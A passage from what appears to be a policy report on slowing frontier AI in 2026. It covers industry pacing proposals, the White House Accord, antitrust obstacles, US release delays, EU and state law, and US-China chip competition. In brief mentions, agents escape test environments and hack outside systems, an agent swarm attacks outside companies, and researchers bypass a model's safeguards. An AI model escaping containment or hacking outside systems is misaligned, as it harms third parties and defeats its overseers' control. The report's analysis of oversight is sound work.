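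### The employees' statement and Amodei's three steps

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, because those tools do not yet exist. They did not ask any company to slow down.

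The statement therefore sets no limit that anyone could check or enforce, but it may still make an agreement easier. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. If the companies are in a trust dilemma, learning that rivals' senior researchers want the same option makes restraint less risky. Schulman also wanted laboratories to start designing the tools before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse.

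Amodei's September plan goes further. First, every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not insist on that order and expects some steps to be much harder than others.

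The first step in Amodei's outline provides a way to check compliance with a limit, but the limit itself comes only in the second step, and the outline leaves open what it would measure and what the figure would be. His reason for hurry was a fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked outside companies in July could take over the entire internet. An agreement meant to prevent that would have to be working by September 2027 at the latest.

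The quick endorsements from the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI on September 12 and 13 did not commit any of them to a specific measure, figure or date.

### OpenAI's limits

In October, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon discover that pacing is difficult, and that getting every frontier developer to agree on how to do it is even harder.

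In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Eight days later, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), these limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Companies would also have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

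Perplexity has a practical advantage as the quantity to limit. A developer can measure it during pretraining, before later training has turned the model into a capable agent, so a limit could take effect early. The main technical obstacle is that each company uses its own tokenizer. An evaluator could get round this by giving every model the same secret text and dividing by its length in bytes, the units in which computers store text:

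bits per byte = L × N / (B × ln 2)

L is the log-perplexity, N the number of tokens and B the number of bytes. Suppose two models both have a log-perplexity of 0.76, but the first model's tokens average four bytes and the second's average three. The first scores 0.27 bits per byte and the second 0.37, so the second predicts the text less well.

Choosing the threshold is harder. A natural threshold would be a log-perplexity of 0.70, around which Pachocki expects new abilities. OpenAI would need almost three years to get there from 0.76 at the rate Cotra and Denain measured before February 2026, but less than five months at the rate since then. Companies negotiating over such a number would not know whether they would reach it in months or years.

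A company could also keep to a perplexity limit and still improve its models through later training, which produced most of OpenAI's gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to capture those gains. They would also have to compare models with people, as Altman and Brockman want, because perplexity is a poor basis for that comparison. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predict the next token better than people do.

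Amodei's second step would limit the rate of progress, whereas OpenAI would limit the level of capability. Leaders have a reason to prefer a rate limit, and followers a level limit. If the leader reached a level limit and stopped while five points ahead on Epoch's index, a follower improving by 14 points a year would catch up in about four months. Under a common rate limit, the leader could keep its lead indefinitely. Companies that keep overtaking one another may find it easier to compromise, since none can be sure whether it will be ahead when the limit takes effect.

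Anthropic and OpenAI now share data on how fast their models are improving but disagree about how to measure progress and when to slow down, according to Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a policy framework OpenAI published in June detailed how federal law should override state law but was much vaguer about measurement methods, thresholds and the choice of assessors.

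### The White House Accord

The heads of the rival companies did sign one document together that autumn, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain, because President Trump prefers that name. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. It fills one page, plus a page of signatures, and commits each company to four layers of control:

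- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as after release. Companies must also make sure that their models do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

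The first layer covers training, so it applies to models that customers have never seen. But the Accord sets no limit on the pace of development, no threshold at which a company must stop, and no penalty for breaking it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump told reporters it was morally binding and AI companies should police themselves. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that it lets the companies decide how much oversight they get (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

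Two clauses in the accord could lead to stronger controls. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the companies agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the controls into law. The signatories and their allies already read the document differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. Nvidia may also resist some extensions of the accord, such as a limit on computing power, which would reduce its sales.

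| Proposal | Quantity to limit | Threshold | Check | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement | Left to future work | Left to future work | Tools still to be developed | None |
| Amodei's plan | Rate of progress | Open | Embedded evaluators | Legal penalties, if governments make it compulsory |
| OpenAI's proposals | Perplexity, other measurements, ability relative to people | To be agreed, and may loosen | Proof of safeguards before each step | To be agreed |
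| White House Accord | None | None | Outside auditors of safety controls | Damage to reputation |

The lack of penalties for breaking an agreement may matter less than it seems to. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep to a safe pace because each knows that if it speeds up, its rival will start racing again. This threat can work without a court, but the companies need to agree on a pace and detect breaches quickly, because a company that hides its capabilities has time to build a lead.

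### Why a joint pause looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, an approach known as the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", meaning without considering the justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, because customers usually end up paying more or getting less. A joint pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might treat it the same way.

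Regulators have already applied similar reasoning to the pace of research. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued four carmakers and their trade association for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could reply that those agreements held back a public benefit, whereas a pause would prevent harm.

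American courts may not accept safety as a defence for agreements that limit competition. An engineers' association once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, calling it a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and claims by consumers and state attorneys general.

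The risk depends on how companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. Work resumes once the danger is below an agreed level. Felstead compares several versions:

- Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
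- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output.
- The companies sign a formal agreement with one another. This carries the most risk and might be illegal per se.

A written threshold, a duty to notify rivals, inspections and penalties would make a pause work, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were. The employees' statement is legally safe because competitors may jointly ask the government for a policy, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1961.

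Trump's signature on the Accord would not protect a pause from antitrust law either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, and ruled that officials' approval could not excuse them without authority from Congress. The Accord itself does not restrict output, so it needs little protection. Its regular meetings would become legally riskier if the companies used them to agree on a pace of development.

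### The subscribers' lawsuit and the case for a waiver

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The suit was 11 weeks old on December 5, and antitrust cases often take years.

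The subscribers have to show that the companies agreed on something. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour alone is not enough. The subscribers' obvious evidence is the endorsements that came within a day of Amodei's essay. But the companies kept launching models, and OpenAI could attribute its pauses to its own security failures. A formal numerical limit would have made the subscribers' case much stronger.

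Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Events partly support Altman, because 11 days after the suit the companies publicly agreed to meet regularly on safety standards. But none of them has tested the law with a binding limit on development, which carries the greatest legal risk.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Companies can use an exemption as cover for ordinary collusion, such as keeping out newcomers or postponing costly improvements. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead wants that guidance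 to specify when courts should judge a pause by the rule of reason.

Guidance would probably be enough for companies to share test results or discuss common standards. It is less likely to be enough for a binding limit, because it does not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and private plaintiffs brought the September lawsuit. Congress could remove most of the problem by requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies obeying a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

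The Defense Production Act might offer some protection to AI companies that agree to slow down. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors for national defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. For AI, the government would have to supervise the agreement and justify a slowdown as a defence measure. That would be difficult to justify while officials describe faster AI development as a national advantage.

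Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body. It could choose a measure and revise the threshold as models improve, so that rivals would not have to bargain over every change. American law treats standards bodies more leniently than cartels. A 2004 act guarantees them the rule of reason and lets them avoid triple damages if they follow open procedures and notify the government. But the act does not protect the companies taking part, and a voluntary standard has force only if customers, insurers or governments require it.

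### Who sets the limits and who checks them

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues against letting the companies design any of this. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic and expects the company to revise them when they get in its way. That worry is reasonable, since Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. A rate limit would also favour whichever company was ahead when the limit began. Karpf would prefer regulators to act, and cites former FTC chair Lina Khan's view that the agency could do much more to hold companies liable for harm.

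Karpf also criticizes the idea of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf objects that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Karpf argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff beside them will eventually apply to join the company, while evaluators who earn the same will depend on the industry's money. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who considers METR too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

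The usual reply is that outside evaluators and the law can together take the decision away from the companies. Amodei's essay calls on governments to require other frontier companies to match the access Anthropic is offering. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. If such a rule became law, a company could no longer dismiss all its evaluators after a bad report.

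A law requiring embedded evaluators would not settle who chooses and pays them. Karpf likens them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. American law already required Enron to have an outside auditor, but Enron chose the firm and paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half for work other than the audit. Congress responded by restricting the other services that auditors could sell to their clients and creating a board to inspect auditors, funded by a levy on companies and brokers.

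AI companies could pay a similar levy to a body that assigned evaluators and decided how long they stayed. An evaluator's income would then depend less on its findings, though the levy would not create more people with the necessary skills. The arrangement could also help companies avoid breaking the law on collusion, because rivals do not need to see one another's research plans to trust a slowdown. An evaluator could examine each company's training records and tell the others only whether that company had kept to the limit.

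## Government rules and their effect on release dates

When the law requires AI companies to slow down, each can do so without colluding with its rivals and can expect them to slow down too. How much a rule slows AI depends on the stage of development it applies to, since a rule on releases doesn't restrict training or internal use. In June 2026 the US government restricted the release of frontier models for the first time, keeping two models from the public, one for 19 days and the other for 13.

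### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, two months after Anthropic revealed how good its Mythos model was at hacking. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

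The 30 days end when the first outside partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. They also don't necessarily delay the release, because the government can examine a model while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

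A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If a finished model had to wait the full 90 days, the trend on Epoch's index would rise about 3.5 points during the wait, compared with just over one point in 30 days.

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. On September 3, OpenAI began gradually releasing GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026). OpenAI had already slowed Astra for its own safety reasons, so the launch date does not show whether the government's review delayed it further.

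### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The department let some American organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned on July 1, 19 days after the order.

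The US government's order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later found that eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one attack demonstration Fable had written. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. Anthropic's account is more detailed, but the company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger.

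The withdrawal led Anthropic to train a new filter for Fable that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, along with computing power to test them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

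The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The Commerce Department did not exempt them from the Mythos controls until June 26, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For two weeks, the order limited who could use the model inside the company, but Anthropic could still train new ones.

The order's legal basis is uncertain. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had concluded in three earlier opinions that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Because the controls have ended, the courts may never decide whether the government can impose such controls again.

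### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, while the administration worked on the framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved. It released the model to the public on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

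This is the clearest measurement of a delay, because Altman said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on June 26. The request therefore delayed access for most customers by 13 days. Some outsiders already had access, and the head of one software company said on the day of the public launch that he had been testing the model for months.

Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" after discussions with officials, so the time spent on these discussions may have improved the model's safeguards. But OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, since it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against hackers.

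### Licensing by another name

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to a licensing system, in which the government decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and Conner thinks the threat of similar treatment makes cooperation voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June. In July, officials also began choosing which companies could use new models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026),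 a reposted CNBC report.

A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases, and the executive order expressly rules out a mandatory licence. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create one without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. This legal limit protects a company only if it is willing to sue. OpenAI complied with an informal request, so there was nothing for a court to overturn.

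"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, but whether the term still applies is harder to judge because the framework is secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, lists what remained unknown in October, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). An ordinary licence would at least have published criteria and a right of appeal. Without them, a company cannot predict how long a review will take or be sure that its rivals face the same review.

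### State laws

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. They must also regularly send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but generally gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

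Neither law sets a waiting period or requires the state's permission to release a model. A company can publish its California report on launch day, so that law need not delay the release. It does give officials some information about models that customers have not seen.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it does not require approval before a launch. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later, in Europe as well as the United States. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers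 3%* (2026).

*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, blames Europe's heavy-handed regulation for delaying products. There are well-known examples of such delays, but they involve other laws.

| Product | Delay | Law involved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Unavailable for about four weeks | Privacy |
| Google's Bard, 2023 | Reached the EU 114 days after the US and Britain | Privacy |
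| Meta's AI assistant, 2024–25 | Launched about nine months after Meta postponed it | Privacy |
| Apple's AI features on iPhones, 2024–25 | Reached the EU about five months after the US | Competition, according to Apple |

Most of these delays were much longer than the American ones, but they applied only in Europe. Google kept improving Bard while Europeans waited for it. A rule on sales in one region can delay releases there by months without slowing frontier development.

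The AI Act could affect development more if it covers what companies do before a release. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly already asked how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026).

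Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to such tests, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the Act also requires providers of the most capable models to reduce risks that may come from "development", as well as from sale and use. An explanatory passage in the Act exempts purely internal use only if it does not affect people's rights, and an agent that breaks into outside systems may well affect them. If those lawyers are right, a company could avoid most of the Act for as long as it kept a model internal. If the Commission's powers instead cover testing, it could require changes during testing that might slow the next model.

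| Measure | Stage it reaches | Known effect on dates |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Before release to partners | No separate delay known |
| US export controls | Release, and use by foreign staff | 19 days for Fable; 14 for Mythos's first returning users |
| US request on GPT-5.6 | Public release | 13 days |
| EU AI Act | Sale in the EU; coverage of earlier stages disputed | No delay known |
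| California's SB 53 | Release, plus reports on internal use | No delay known |

None of these measures is known to have delayed a training run. The training pauses of 2026 were the companies' own decisions, although fear of regulation may have influenced them.

### The bills in Congress

Federal AI legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and their leaders want a bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

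Within six months, Anthropic has put forward three versions of what a law should do. In June, it proposed rules modelled on aviation safety. Qualified outsiders would test large models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model's deployment if the risk was unacceptable.

The draft bill that Politico published on October 16 was more limited. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). By Anthropic's account of the Fable case, the government could not have met that standard in June. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic later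 called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Center for American Progress describes two bills introduced by the summer, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address frontier risks and the government's power to restrict models. It wants any such power to be temporary and subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn a decision. These protections would make arbitrary decisions less likely than they are now, though a developer might still lose weeks of sales before winning its case.

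Amodei's November essay goes furthest. It sets out five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A waiting period would limit the use of new models to build better ones.
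- The government would pace the frontier, for instance by blocking models that cross a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could block training and internal use as well as releases, if it followed a set procedure. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over it, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle when a model is too dangerous. He would prefer a research compute cap, which limits the computing power a developer may use for AI research.

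Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. He would let federal law override state rules on ordinary matters such as labelling AI content, but not on frontier safety.

### The waiting period as a law

Under Amodei's proposal, nobody could use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could make the period much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of the same kind, but Amodei's rule would bind every company.

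The effect of delaying a company's use of new models in its own research depends heavily on the length of the delay. If the company produced a significantly better model every three months, a 60-day delay would leave it about a month to use each one for research before the next arrived. With a 90-day delay, its research would almost always depend on the previous model. The company could still sell the new model during the delay, so the rule would reduce its revenue less than a ban on releases of the same length.

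A law would have to define "significantly greater". If the threshold were too high, a company could improve its models in small steps and never trigger the waiting period. Lifland's estimates of the delay assume that the rule applies to every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous. The law would also have to define which uses count as improving a future model. For example, staff could use a new model to fix the company's billing software, but perhaps not to fix the software that manages its training data. Embedded evaluators could check the records of internal use, so the waiting period would work best with Amodei's third principle.

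Another problem is that once the model is on sale, a rival could use it for research during the wait. The ban as Amodei words it would also cover such use, but companies abroad could ignore the ban.

### Common rules and who bears them

Rules that apply to every company should keep cautious developers from falling behind their rivals, but the American measures in June did this badly. Anthropic had to stop selling its best model while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, and two weeks passed before the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Anthropic has since asked for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. But even if every release were delayed equally, each company would still want to finish its model first, because the delay, like the Accord in Gan's model, would not limit research.

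Rules on releases can still slow development indirectly. A long enough ban would cut the revenue that pays for the next model and keep the developer from learning how customers use the current one. A ban of two or three weeks is too short for either effect to matter much. Longer bans might also lead companies to keep their strongest models for internal research, where outsiders know least about them. That is a good reason for a law to cover internal use from the start.

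Critics also argue that government review protects the largest companies. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House showed its framework to selected firms and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 groups from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. A large company can also withstand a delay more easily. Anthropic kept selling its other models while Fable was unavailable, but a start-up with one product would have had nothing to sell. Both known delays so far, however, have affected market leaders. Requirements that apply only above a certain revenue, as several of California's do, would exempt most newcomers.

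The remaining worry is that rules will help foreign competitors. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis company RANE, warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell their models abroad. Delays of 13 and 19 days are short compared with American companies' lead, which Amodei thinks is 6 to 12 months at most. The risk to foreign sales is more serious because the June 12 order was aimed at foreign users and took effect immediately. A company outside the United States that lost access to Fable has a reason to choose a Chinese open-weight model next time, since it can keep running its own copy whatever the American or Chinese government decides.

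## Competition between the United States and China

The usual American objection to slowing AI development is that China would not slow down too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave that reason for ruling out a pause. The danger of slowing down alone depends on how long the American lead is, and on whether Chinese developers could keep up their present pace while the Americans slowed.

### The length of the lead

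The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated the gap at about eight months. Like Epoch's index, CAISI's scale combines many tests, using the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high as DeepSeek's.

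DeepSeek's own test results implied a gap of only two months. CAISI's figure is more reliable because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that are not public. On PortBench, a private programming test, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a low of four months and a high of 14. It also found that the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, had trailed closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. But catching up would probably take longer than four months, because American companies had covered the eight-point gap on Epoch's index unusually fast. A follower improving at the trend rate of 14 points a year would need about seven months.

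In July the American lead seemed to shrink. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on a popular leaderboard of text models and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On Epoch's index Kimi K3 scored 158 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 163, a gap of about four months at the trend rate. But the British and American testing institutes placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). By November the American record on Epoch's index was 174, 16 points above Kimi K3, though newer Chinese models may have closed part of that gap.

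Some reports describe a very small US lead. Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%. But converting a percentage gap into months requires knowing how fast the scores rise, and strong models often have similar scores even when one came out much later.

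All these estimates compare released models. Anthropic and OpenAI were using much stronger models internally by November, so the actual American lead may be longer, unless Chinese companies are also holding back comparable models. Seven months is a reasonable estimate of the lead in released models.

### Chips and export controls

The gap in computing power is much wider. Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026). China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more power for the same work. Comparing single sites can mislead because companies also spread work across several data centres, but spending figures also suggest a large gap. In one year Anthropic spent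 more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI.

Export controls help explain the difference. Since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The main measure of a chip's power is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores almost 16,000, more than three times the limit of 4,800. Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, which scores about 2,400. Separate controls on chipmaking machines make it hard for Chinese factories to produce equivalents of the restricted chips in large numbers.

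The US government has not applied the controls consistently. Under certain conditions, it has let Nvidia sell China the H200, which scores about the same as the H100. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites this as a sign that the government does not always act as if it were in a race.

Chinese companies could also avoid the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. On November 15, 2026, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, announced a rule to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that use advanced chips now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless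 the buyer is a qualifying American company.

The rule took effect on November 19. A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Zhipu, now called Z.AI, was behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. The source expected the new chip rule to delay the launch further, into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Both forecasts come from unnamed people, and the rule was too new to have caused the existing delays.

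Chinese developers have adapted mainly by getting more from each chip. On November 23 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). The company says a new design lets it match models three to four times that size. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Chinese chips are also improving. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial customer traffic for one of its smaller models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Serving customers is easier than training a frontier model, but using Huawei chips for it frees Nvidia chips for training.

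Distillation has been another way to save computing power. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, summarises accusations that Chinese companies have distilled American models. Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies, which it says used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes 28.8 million of the exchanges to Alibaba and 3.4 million to Moonshot. These are Anthropic's own counts, and the company was using the issue to press for stricter rules. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic urged tighter export controls, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap by copying.

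The controls have not steadily widened the US lead. By the think tank's rough reading of Epoch's data, the gap fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew to 9 by November 2025. Without the controls, the gap might have closed completely.

### How long a slower leader would stay ahead

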